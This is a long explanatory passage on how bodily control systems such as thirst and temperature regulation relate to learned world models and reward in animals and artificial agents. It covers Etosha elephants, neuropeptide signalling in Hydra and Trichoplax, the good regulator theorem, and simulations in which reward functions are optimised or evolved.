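# How bodily control systems shape learned models of the world in animals and artificial agents

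## What are homeostasis, interoception and a learned world model?

Animals stay alive only while their temperature, the salt in their blood and their stores of energy remain within narrow limits. Chemical signals and simple reflexes kept bodies within these limits long before any animal had a brain that could learn the layout of its surroundings. In mammals and many other animals, old control systems in the body and the lower parts of the brain produce needs such as thirst, and the animal uses what it has learned about the world to meet them. Physiologists, neuroscientists and psychologists study how these control systems and learned knowledge shape each other, and so do some computer scientists, who build artificial agents with needs of their own.

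One example is the elephants of Etosha National Park in Namibia, which researchers tracked individually for two years across a savannah with few landmarks and widely scattered waterholes. According to the Royal Society's summary, *An elephant never forgets the way to the watering hole* (2015), the elephants headed fast and straight for water, chose a waterhole while still several kilometres away, and picked the nearest one 90% of the time. Memory is the obvious explanation, but it is still an inference because, as the review *Memory-Based Navigation in Elephants* points out, all the evidence for mental maps in wild elephants comes from their behaviour.

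A thirsty elephant needs one system that detects that its body is short of water and another that predicts where water is. Without the second system, it would be thirsty but would wander about. If it had only the second, it would know every waterhole in the park but have no reason to walk to one at any particular time.

### Keeping the body within limits

Homeostasis means keeping bodily variables such as temperature, blood salt and energy stores within the range an organism can survive. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in the 1920s and popularised it in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932). W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), extended the idea from physiology to behaviour. In his *Design for a Brain*, behaviour succeeds if it keeps a few essential variables within their survivable range. Virgo,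 Biehl and colleagues credit that book with the notion of a viability boundary, beyond which the organism dies (*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, 2025).

Within the survivable range, there is usually a value that regulation tends to restore, which physiologists call the set point. For water, the most important variable is blood osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. Most vertebrates hold it at around 300 to 350 milliosmoles, according to *The neurobiology of thirst and salt appetite* (Grove and Knight, 2024). A set point can change. For example, pregnancy and lactation lower the osmolality that the body maintains and increase thirst. The term describes what the body does and doesn't imply that any cell stores the target value.

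The simplest way to hold a variable near its set point is negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers a response that reduces it. Researchers know many of the steps in thirst, for example. When blood becomes more concentrated, it draws water out of cells. Certain neurons in two small structures, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis (OVLT), shrink as they lose water, and the shrinking probably opens channels in their membranes that make them fire. Their firing leads to drinking and to the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to water. Both responses bring the concentration back down. In humans, a 1% to 3% rise in concentration is enough to cause thirst. In the 1950s the physiologist Bengt Andersson triggered the loop artificially by infusing small amounts of concentrated salt solution into the hypothalamus of goats, and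 one goat drank nine litres in an hour.

A weakness of negative feedback is that it acts only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrated this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet when ice-cold air is blown past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the body responds before the blood cools. In their account, the feedback loop is only a backup for this earlier response.

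Physiologists now call this kind of regulation allostasis: regulation that acts before a deviation occurs, on the basis of a prediction. The prediction may be built in, as it presumably is in the cow's response to cold skin, or the animal may have to learn it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, list among their examples the release of insulin before a meal begins, and shivering in response to a cue that has come to predict cold. Animals also drink during meals, often before the food has changed their blood at all. In fact most drinking, as Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) note in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, starts and stops too quickly for the composition of the blood to control it directly. (Writers differ over how much the word allostasis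 covers. Keramati and Gutkin associate it with theories in which anticipation is purely reflexive. Others, including the neuroscientists discussed below, use it for predictive regulation of every kind, and the wide sense is the more useful one.)

All of this depends on interoception, the sensing and representation of the body's internal state. Thirst draws on at least two internal senses. The shrinking neurons respond to concentration, while pressure sensors in the heart and large blood vessels signal a fall in blood volume to the brain, mainly through the vagus nerve. Grove and Knight report that researchers, by blocking one signal at a time, have estimated that concentration accounts for about 70% of the drinking caused by dehydration and volume for the other 30%. Interoception produces the feeling of thirst, but much of it never reaches awareness, and vasopressin acts without any feeling.

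### The parts of the brain involved

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain, just above the pituitary gland. It controls the release of many hormones and plays a large part in regulating hunger, thirst and body temperature. The subfornical organ and the OVLT lie nearby, beside the third ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity. Unlike most of the brain, they are outside the blood-brain barrier, the vessel lining that keeps many substances in the blood away from neurons, so they can detect these substances directly.

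The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. Its circuits control breathing and heartbeat, and signals from the heart and gut arrive there first. The midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, contains the dopamine neurons that matter most for reward, in two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. These neurons send long fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps choose actions, and release the signalling chemical dopamine there.

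The insular cortex, or insula, is a fold of the brain's outer sheet beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. Katsumi, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*, describe its middle and rear portion as the primary interoceptive cortex, meaning that it handles signals from inside the body roughly as the visual cortex handles signals from the eyes. Signals from the two thirst-sensing organs reach the insula and the nearby cingulate cortex, and Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, argue that this produces the sensation of thirst. Several cortical areas, including the front of the insula, also send fibres straight back to the hypothalamus and brainstem, providing a direct route for what the cortex has learned to influence the organs.

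### Learning where the water is

A world model is a learned representation that predicts what will happen next, including what would follow from possible actions. The elephant's might include the direction of each waterhole, how long the walk takes, and which ones dry up first. It needn't look like a map. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani proposes a test that fits ordinary usage well: a real internal model makes predictions that stand for particular features of the world, and the agent can use them to guide its actions.

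Learning what is out there is different from learning what to do about it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science, and by now also of neuroscience, that deals with the latter. A learner tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward over time. The quantity that drives the learning is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the simplest version, with $r$ for the reward, $V$ for the learned value of an action and $\alpha$ for a learning rate between 0 and 1,

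$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta .$$

Suppose an elephant at a dead tree can turn north towards a waterhole and expects a reward of 4 from doing so. It finds water worth 10. The error is 6, so with a learning rate of one half the stored value rises to 7. After a second visit with the same reward, it rises to 8.5. If the waterhole is then dry, the error is −8.5 and the value drops to 4.25. Fuller versions of this rule add the value of the situation an action leads to, so value spreads backwards from the water to the path and then to the tree.

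Many dopamine neurons behave much like $\delta$. They fire more than usual when a reward is better than the animal expected, and less than usual when an expected reward does not come. This is the main reason neuroscientists adopted reinforcement learning as a theory of the brain.

The elephant that stores the number 8.5 for "turn north at the dead tree" is using model-free learning, which means it chooses by the stored values of past actions. This takes little computation, but the number doesn't record why turning north was good, and it changes only when the elephant turns north again and experiences the result. In model-based learning, the animal predicts the consequences of each action and values them at the time of the choice. A model-based elephant represents that north leads to a waterhole and that the waterhole holds water. If it meets a fallen tree across the path, or learns that the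 waterhole has dried up, it can change its plan before taking a step. This requires more computation and memory. An animal can use both methods, so one that appears to plan may sometimes be acting out of habit.

The equation does not specify where $r$ comes from. In an artificial learner, a programmer usually supplies it. In an animal, some outcomes are primary rewards, meaning that the animal does not have to learn to find them rewarding. Water in a dry mouth is presumably one of them. One influential proposal equates primary reward with the reduction of drive, the motivational pressure that a bodily need produces.

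Predictive processing is a rather different picture of the brain. It holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive, and uses the mismatch to correct them. Both this mismatch and the error in predicting reward are called prediction errors, which causes confusion. A sensory prediction error measures how far a signal differed from the one expected, regardless of whether the difference was good or bad, while a reward prediction error measures how much better or worse things went than expected. Katsumi and colleagues regard allostasis as one case of predictive processing and go further, proposing that predictive regulation of the body's energy is at the core of what the human brain does. Part of their evidence is a brain-imaging study of more than 500 people at rest, in which activity in cortical areas connected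 to the body's control centres rose and fell together across two large networks. This fits the proposal but doesn't establish it, because correlated activity at rest is compatible with the networks doing many other jobs. A related theory, active inference, extends predictive processing to action by treating behaviour as a way of making predictions come true.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

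Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant thought they had proved that every good regulator contains a model of what it regulates, as one might expect if good regulation depends on prediction. They considered a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy.

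The proof starts by supposing that the best possible regulator sometimes gives two different responses to the same state of the system, and that these lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then make the outcomes less spread out by giving one response more often and the other less often, so it wasn't the best possible regulator. Both responses must therefore lead to the same outcome, which makes one of them unnecessary. Removing the unnecessary responses for every state leaves a regulator with exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby required only this one-way correspondence from states to responses to call the regulator a model. They concluded that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must form models of its environment as it learns.

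Conant and Ashby's conclusion goes well beyond what they proved. They allowed that some equally good regulators are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. The more serious problem is how little "model" means here. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator. Its angle is trivially a function of the hole's position, since it is the same for every position, but the putter models nothing. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has direct access to the state of the system, whereas an animal has only its senses. Even with that repaired, the result shows only that the best regulator *behaves like* one that first works out the state of the world and then acts on it, not that this is what happens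 inside it.

Virgo and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including one that regulates its own body. They start with a set of pairs, each combining an internal state of the animal with a state of its surroundings. An animal that starts in any of these pairs stays within its limits from then on. An observer can treat the surroundings paired with each internal state as what the animal "believes" about the world, and these beliefs change consistently as the animal acts and senses. But the beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator of a door, with a single belief that never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects clue by clue also counts, and the model attributed to the detective tracks something real. Most animals fall between these two cases.

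The good regulator principle is true in a weak form, but that form doesn't require a rich learned model of the world. Wentworth's repair of the principle gives a better idea of when one is needed. He showed that a regulator must store a summary of the state of the world if it chooses optimally, receives information now that it will use later, stores no more than it needs, and may later face many different tasks. An elephant's situation is similar. It may pass a waterhole in the morning when it isn't thirsty, then need water, food or salt by evening. Since it can't tell in advance which it will need, it does best to remember the place itself, not just whether it was worth visiting that morning. No animal chooses optimally or stores the bare minimum, so the argument gives a reason to expect world models in such animals but doesn't prove that they have them.

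### Two problems

Keramati and Gutkin observe that theories of homeostasis and theories of learning each explain what the other leaves out. Feedback models of homeostasis explain why an animal short of water should drink, but not how it comes to make a long walk to water through country that changes with the seasons. Reinforcement learning explains how the animal could learn the walk, but takes it as given that water is rewarding.

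A recurring problem in this subject is how fixed circuits can assign value to things that the animal knows only through learning. Genes can specify a neuron that fires when the blood is salty, but not a particular waterhole in Etosha, or which cells in a particular elephant's brain will come to represent it. Yet that waterhole has to become attractive to the elephant. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review of experiments that are mostly far simpler than finding a waterhole in the wild, still treats as an open question how thirst makes water rewarding to a mouse, and how the water, or a cue that predicts it, then produces a dopamine signal.

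The other problem is that an animal's needs change by the hour, while its knowledge of the world changes slowly. The waterhole is worth a long walk when the elephant is thirsty, but almost nothing once the elephant has drunk its fill, even though the waterhole is in the same place and nearly as full. A value stored during yesterday's thirst may therefore be badly wrong today. An animal can correct that value in advance only if the current state of its body affects what its learned model predicts or how the animal values the prediction.

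## How did animals regulate their bodies before they had brains?

The earliest animals lacked the neurons, hypothalamus and bloodstream that thirst depends on in mammals, yet their cells still had to act together to move, feed and reproduce. These cells already signalled to each other with chemicals. Biologists disagree about how much those signals could do by themselves, and about whether the first nervous systems evolved from them.

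### Signalling without nerve fibres

The most varied of these chemicals are neuropeptides, short protein fragments that cells release to signal to other cells. Despite the name, cells that aren't neurons make them too. A cell first makes a long precursor protein, which enzymes cut at particular points, sometimes into more than thirty similar peptides. The cell stores these in small sacs called vesicles. When something such as light or a shortage of food excites the cell, the vesicles empty into the fluid outside. The peptides drift to many cells, most of which don't react because they lack the matching receptor. When a peptide binds to its receptor on a cell, the receptor sets off reactions inside that may make the cell contract or release a peptide of its own.

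Jékely (2021), in *The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems*, shows how complex a network this allows with an example of two peptides and two receptors. Each receptor responds to a different peptide. A sending cell can release either peptide or both, and a receiving cell can carry either receptor or both. Peptide 1 therefore has two kinds of sender (cells that release it alone and cells that release both peptides) and two kinds of receiver, which makes four links. Peptide 2 has another four, for a total of eight. A cell with both receptors may also respond differently to the two peptides together than to either alone, so an animal could react to a combination of conditions, such as light plus hunger, without nerve fibres. Many peptides are possible, since a chain of only five amino acids can have $20^5$, or 3.2 million, different sequences.

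The chemical brain hypothesis holds that the first nervous systems were networks of excitable cells that influenced each other through diffusing chemicals, mainly peptides. These cells did not yet have synapses, the close contacts across which neurons pass fast signals. The jellyfish *Clytia* has a simple circuit that works roughly this way. Light-sensitive cells covering its gonad release a peptide at dawn. The peptide binds to receptors on the egg cells and triggers spawning. A mutation in the light-sensing protein impairs the peptide's release.

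### The evidence from living animals

*Trichoplax* is a placozoan, a flat marine animal about a millimetre across with no neurons or muscles. It makes more than ten neuropeptides, each in different cells. When researchers add some of these peptides to the water, the animal crinkles, rotates or flattens. Some peptide-making cells look like sensory cells, which suggests that they release peptides in response to something in the surroundings, but nobody has identified what.

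When Jékely published the hypothesis, nobody had found a neuropeptide in sponges, which also lack neurons. A year later, *Premetazoan Origin of Neuropeptide Signaling* (Yañez-Guerra, Thiel and Jékely, 2022) reported precursors of two, phoenixin and nesfatin, in sponges and in a choanoflagellate, a member of the single-celled group most closely related to animals. The genes are therefore older than animals, but the peptides' effect on choanoflagellate behaviour is still unknown, according to the review *What is it like to be a choanoflagellate?*. A green alga makes a peptide with a clearer function, which is to attract mating partners. To make it, the alga uses an enzyme that animals use to finish their neuropeptides.

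Many more peptides appeared later. Jékely traces at least six families, including the insulin-like peptides, to the common ancestor of cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and their relatives) and bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side, from worms to humans). Thiel, Franz-Wachtel and colleagues (2018), in *Xenacoelomorph Neuropeptidomes Reveal a Major Expansion of Neuropeptide Systems*, accept only three families as clearly shared by the two groups. The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as the same family, since most of the cnidarian receptors that Thiel and colleagues examined were closer to each other than to any particular bilaterian receptor. The later expansion in bilaterians is less disputed. Elphick, Mirabeau and Larhammar (2018), in *Evolution of neuropeptide signalling systems*, trace at least 30 systems, each a peptide with its receptor, to the common ancestor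 of insects, molluscs and vertebrates.

One of those systems includes vasopressin, the hormone that acts on the kidneys during thirst. Insects and molluscs have versions of it, and so do some xenacoelomorphs, simple marine worms with no excretory organs. This signal may therefore have existed before kidneys did, though some biologists think the worms' ancestors had excretory organs and lost them.

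These findings show that chemical signalling is very old and can coordinate a whole small animal. They are less informative about homeostasis, because the experiments on *Trichoplax* and *Clytia* concern movement and spawning, and neither shows an animal using a peptide to hold an internal variable near a set point.

### Why size was a problem

Diffusion is fast over short distances and hopelessly slow over long ones. The typical time $t$ that a molecule takes to drift a distance $x$ is roughly

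$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{2D},$$

where $D$ measures how readily it diffuses. Oxytocin, a peptide of nine amino acids, has a $D$ of about $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$ square centimetres per second. It therefore takes about a tenth of a second to drift ten micrometres, the width of a cell, but nearly twenty minutes to drift a millimetre and more than a day to drift a centimetre. It also becomes more dilute on the way. Jékely estimates that one peptide-releasing cell can signal across a few tens of micrometres at most.

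An animal can get around this by spreading many identical cells across a tissue, as *Clytia* does on its gonad. Each cell can also grow branches, which give it more surface for releasing peptides. Jékely proposes that nerve fibres began this way. In the larva of *Platynereis*, a marine worm, sensory cells that release peptides are more branched than other sensory cells. Many of them have no ordinary synapses, so their branches presumably serve to release peptides. He suggests that synapses then evolved to link peptide-releasing cells of the same type, making them all fire at once. Synapses would have begun to control muscles only later, as bodies grew and speed began to matter.

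Circulation removed the limit, because a peptide released into moving body fluid can reach every organ quickly. Jékely wonders whether circulation first evolved to carry peptides. Some worms under a millimetre long have a circulatory system, although oxygen can reach all their tissues by diffusion alone. One test would be to stop such a worm's heart and see whether it suffocates or loses hormonal control first.

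### A chemical network in Hydra

*Hydra*, a small freshwater cnidarian, has no brain. Its 200 to 1,000 neurons form two nets, one in the outer layer of the body and one in the inner layer, and no nerve fibre is known to cross the jelly between them. In *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris*, De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues (2026) used only computational analysis of existing genetic data to investigate whether peptides could connect the two nets.

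They searched for precursor genes and found 16, encoding about 61 probable peptides. They then picked 65 likely receptors by their resemblance to receptors that other researchers had confirmed in a sea anemone. With AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, they scored how well each peptide would bind to each receptor, and they kept the 433 best pairs. Finally, they worked out which neurons make which peptides and receptors, and calculated the strength of every link from that. (The counts don't quite agree. With 61 peptides and 65 receptors there are 3,965 possible pairs, of which 433 is about 11%, close to the top 10% that the researchers meant to keep. They give the total as 2,745, which would make it 16%.)

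The resulting network contained nearly half of all possible links, and about half of the neurons had links to themselves. Twenty links ran from the inner layer to the outer and 15 ran the other way, so peptides could plausibly coordinate the two layers. An earlier experiment showed that a single peptide can make *Hydra* somersault.

De La Cruz Rothenfusser and colleagues also simulated the network's activity with the equation

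$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \tanh(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the activity of each cell type, $W$ holds the strengths of the links and $\tau$ sets the speed. From 40 random starting points, the activity settled into one of two stable patterns. They take this as evidence that a chemical network could hold a lasting state, as some networks of synapses can. But they had first scaled the links so that the largest eigenvalue of $W$, a measure of how strongly the network excites itself, was 1.3. At that strength, a single cell type that excites itself already has two stable states, at about +0.75 and −0.75, the non-zero solutions of $x = \tanh(1.3x)$. At any strength below 1 it has only one, at zero. So the two patterns probably owe more to the chosen setting than to anything particular to *Hydra*.

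The model also leaves out distance, on the grounds that *Hydra* stretches and moves too much for fixed positions to be meaningful. This is a large omission because much of the chemical brain hypothesis depends on distance. Predictions from gene sequences can also fail. *A combined strategy of neuropeptide prediction and tandem mass spectrometry* reports that mass spectrometry of a sea anemone's peptides detected none of those that an earlier study had predicted from sequences alone. Chemists have confirmed some of *Hydra*'s peptides, but De La Cruz Rothenfusser and colleagues call their network an initial guide that needs laboratory testing.

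### Did peptides come before synapses?

Even a fully confirmed map of *Hydra* wouldn't show whether peptides or synapses came first, because *Hydra* has both, and its lineage has been evolving separately from ours for more than 600 million years. *Trichoplax* looks like better evidence because it has no synapses, but Elphick and colleagues point out that nobody has ruled out that placozoans and sponges descend from animals that had neurons and lost them. In that case, *Trichoplax* would show how an animal manages after losing its synapses, which may be quite unlike how animals managed before synapses existed. The great age of the peptide genes shows only that cells had the parts early on, not that they had assembled them into networks that coordinated a body.

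Other accounts of the first nervous systems start from electricity, muscle or predation. In the biologist George Mackie's account, sheets of muscle-like cells first passed current from cell to cell through tiny bridges. Synapses later replaced these bridges because they could direct the signal more precisely. Keijzer, van Duijn and Lyon emphasise the need to coordinate muscles across a body. In a related computer model, short fibres growing in random directions helped larger tissues act together, which gives a reason for nerve fibres other than releasing more peptide. Monk and Paulin connect the origin of neurons to predation. Jékely sees many of these accounts as complementary. In his own timeline, synapses became dominant at about the time that animals began to eat each other, around 550 million years ago.

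The accounts differ mainly on what the first fibres and synapses were for. If synapses in cnidarian nerve nets mainly link peptide-releasing cells of the same type, that would support the chemical brain hypothesis. Synapses that mainly run from sensory cells to muscles would fit the other accounts better. Nobody yet knows whether the light-sensitive cells on *Clytia*'s gonad have synapses between them.

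### From peptide-releasing cells to the hypothalamus

Animals kept using peptide signals after synapses evolved. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single neuron can release both a fast transmitter and a peptide, in proportions that depend on how strongly and for how long it fires. In vertebrates, peptide signalling is especially prominent in the hypothalamus, whose neurons release peptides such as vasopressin into the blood.

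*Elementary nervous systems* proposes that such a centre arose as circulation appeared, when sensory cells that released peptides gathered their endings in one place, from which they could secrete into the body fluid. In this account, the cluster later became part of the brain. The *Platynereis* larva has such a centre at its front end. In *Synaptic and peptidergic connectome of a neurosecretory center in the annelid brain*, Williams, Verasztó and colleagues (2017) used electron microscope images of a three-day-old larva to trace every neuron that projects to the centre. They found 70 sensory neurons and eight interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons), with many peptide vesicles in their fibres but very few synapses.

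A similar set of developmental genes is active in the regions that produce the worm's centre and the vertebrate hypothalamus, and in the corresponding region of sea urchins and their relatives. *Expression of NK genes that are not part of the NK cluster*, a study of velvet worms, sets out the argument, based on this similarity, that the common ancestor already had a patch of peptide-releasing cells at the front of its body. Data from acoels, a group of xenacoelomorphs, don't support this, so the patch may have arisen after their lineage split off. A more general worry is that different lineages could have used the same genes independently to build the front of the body.

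Evidence from acorn worms, which are closer relatives of vertebrates than *Platynereis* is, gives the argument some support. Neurons that make the counterparts of several hypothalamic hormones cluster at the base of the acorn worm's proboscis, directly over its heart and kidney. But *Molecular characterization of nervous system organization in the hemichordate acorn worm* does not establish where these neurons' fibres go. *Monoaminergic modulation of photoreception in ascidian*, a study of sea squirts, proposes a somewhat different ancestry, in which the hypothalamus and the retina both derive from one light-sensitive sheet of tissue. The two ideas are partly compatible because some peptide-releasing cells in these centres detect light.

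### From a simple loop to a brain that plans

A hypothalamus-like centre can keep a body within its limits, but it can't find a distant waterhole. In *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston propose how simple control loops could have evolved into brains that plan. Their theory concerns how control is organised, and would apply whether peptides or synapses carried the signals.

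They start with a single homeostatic loop, expressed in the mathematics of active inference. The set point is a fixed prediction that the body is at 37 degrees. When the signal from a heat sensor differs from that prediction, the loop triggers a response such as widening the blood vessels.

Evolution could extend the temperature loop by connecting it to another sense. If dawn light reliably precedes heat, an animal whose light sensors feed into the loop can widen its blood vessels at sunrise, before it warms up. This anticipatory regulation is called allostasis. Evolution could also duplicate the loop and let the copies specialise, for example in fleeing, approaching food or grasping. The animal then needs a way to choose between them. Pezzulo and colleagues attribute this choice to several parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus and the basal ganglia.

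Their other two extensions are hierarchical depth and temporal depth. Hierarchical depth means having levels that track events at different speeds, as when a listener follows both a minute-long melody and notes that last a fraction of a second. With temporal depth, the brain represents past and future states separately from the present one, so the animal can compare where different courses of action would lead. An elephant needs this to set off for water it can't see. Pezzulo and colleagues cite a proposal that foraging drove this step, and note that the hippocampus, which supports navigation, is also active when people imagine the future. New loops join the old ones without fully replacing them. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, draws on this history to explain how genes could give goals to a learned model.

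In one experiment, zebrafish swam through a virtual landscape. To avoid an electric shock, they had to leave a blue zone for a red one, or stay put if the zone was already red. In a third of the fish, researchers found neurons whose activity tracked the difference between the backward motion the fish should see when swimming and the motion they actually saw. These fish were better at avoiding shocks. When the researchers stopped the scene from responding to swimming, the fish kept beating their tails, as expected if they were trying to remove an error that wouldn't go away. This is reasonable evidence that some fish use prediction errors to escape. It is much weaker evidence about evolution, since it comes from one living species on a trained task, and researchers didn't find these neurons in most of the fish.

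Pezzulo and colleagues argue that even a two-neuron reflex, in which a sensory neuron excites a motor neuron, contains a prediction that the sensed quantity is at its set point whatever the circumstances. This keeps their account continuous from reflexes to planning. But if a circuit that doesn't seem to predict anything counts as predicting, then early nervous systems were predictive almost by definition. The claim is more interesting for the loop that responds to dawn, because an experimenter could change the relation between light and heat and see whether the animal's response changes too.

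Pezzulo and colleagues call their sequence tentative and incomplete. They say the same extensions produce the same design in any order, so we can't tell from the design of a living brain which extension came first.

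## Why did evolution give animals drives instead of a wish to reproduce?

Control loops for temperature or water spread because the animals that had them left more descendants. Yet animals don't seem to have reproduction as their single goal. They have separate drives for water, food, warmth, safety and mates. A brain that can plan might seem not to need most of these loops, because it could aim to leave as many descendants as possible and work out for itself that this takes water, warmth and a mate. Theories that derive reward from bodily needs don't explain why animals have separate drives, because they leave the origin of the drives and set points to evolution, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out.

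### Reproduction as a learning signal

An elephant gives birth about 22 months after mating. If giving birth were the only thing she found rewarding, she would make a vast number of other choices, most of them irrelevant, between mating and the reward. Reinforcement learning works poorly with such long delays. Most versions shrink a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004%.

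She would also have only a few births to learn from, and births aren't the right measure of her lasting reproductive success. A calf adds to that only if it grows up and breeds, perhaps after she is dead. Like any animal, she couldn't learn from her own death, so she would miss some of the most useful lessons.

An animal's senses supply a constant stream of information, but *Learning and evolution* notes that this information reflects only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Drives turn part of it into an early signal of how well the animal is doing. Water relieves a dry mouth within seconds, and among the animal's ancestors, those that drank when dehydrated were more likely to live long enough to breed.

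A programmer can avoid some of these difficulties. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding simulated agents directly for the survival of their genes. An agent gets one point for every related genotype still alive, scaled by how similar that genotype is to its own. The program can calculate this reward at every step because it stores every agent's genes, whereas an animal has no sense organ that counts copies of its genes.

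### Separating fitness from reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into one that a computer can answer. A fitness function scores a whole life, roughly as natural selection does. A reward function gives the learner a number at each moment of that life. The problem is then to find the reward function that leads a particular learner to the highest fitness. In a longer treatment, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define this optimal reward as

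$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, e\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

Here a learner $A$ begins life in an environment $e$, drawn at random from a distribution $P$. It learns from a reward $r$ until it dies, and the fitness function $F$ scores its life history $h$. The set $R$ contains every reward the learner can compute, and the optimal reward $r^*$ is the one with the highest average fitness score. $R$ includes a fitness-based reward, which the learner receives exactly when its fitness rises, for example one point for each birth. The optimal reward therefore can't score lower on average than the fitness-based reward. The simulations test whether it scores higher, and by how much.

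One simulation takes place on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food stays in one corner and water in another throughout the agent's life, but the corners differ from one life to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent lives for 75,000 steps and uses model-free learning.

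A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1.0 or 0.5, depending on thirst, for the rare steps without hunger. A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty, although water contributes nothing directly to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and 0.04 was the most successful penalty. Rewards that favoured drinking too strongly kept agents from eating often enough.

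A learner rewarded only for fitness could in principle discover that drinking helps, because value spreads backwards from eating to the steps that made it possible. Adding a penalty for thirst lets the agent learn the value of water when it drinks. The agent inherits a reward that reflects the usefulness of water, which is the same in every life, but has to learn which corner the water is in because that varies. Similarly, an elephant inherits thirst but has to learn and remember where the waterholes are.

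(The search was a computer going through a list, with no population or mutation. It shows that a thirst drive would pay, not that selection would find one. Singh and colleagues also decided in advance that reward could depend on thirst.)

Even a learner with a world model can need such help. In another simulation, a bird that plans with a learned model hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. It can't see a worm until it reaches it, and after each meal the next worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. With a fitness-based reward, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random and 408.7 for the bird with the best reward.

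Singh and colleagues trace the first bird's failure to its model, which is built as if the bird's current observations contained all there is to know. The model therefore keeps predicting food where the bird has found it before, and the bird gets stuck. The best reward function added a bonus for any action the bird had not recently taken from the same spot, equal to $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since it last took that action there. This bonus had nearly seven times the weight of the reward for eating, and it kept the bird searching without correcting the model.

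The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that an agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Drives for eating or sex are useful to animals because no animal has this understanding. The best set of drives for a particular learner therefore depends on what that learner gets wrong.

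It also gives a reason to expect drives that meet no bodily need. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring is useful.

### Letting rewards evolve

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulation in which natural selection shaped what organisms learned. Each organism inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored the organism's situation and stayed fixed for life. The action network selected behaviour and learned to repeat actions that were followed by a better evaluation. An organism whose evaluation network scored danger highly would learn to approach danger, and its line would tend to die out. Evolution therefore determined what counted as good, and learning found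 behaviour that achieved it. Evolution and learning together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, tested whether a liking for food would evolve from nothing. Their agents push themselves around a flat world. Food raises an agent's energy, while moving and merely staying alive lower it. Agents with more energy die less often and have more offspring. At each step an agent receives the reward

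$$r = w_{\text{food}}\, n + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a|,$$

where $n$ is the number of food items it has just eaten and $|a|$ is how hard it is pushing. The two weights start near zero. A newborn inherits its parent's weights with small random changes, but nothing that the parent learned.

After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4 on a scale with a maximum of 10. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for moving helps newborns, which need a reason to move before they have found food, though it could make experienced foragers waste energy.

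The strength of selection mattered too. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents lived about 19 times as long on average and the food weight stayed small. Food was so easy to find there that a strong reward for it made little difference to survival.

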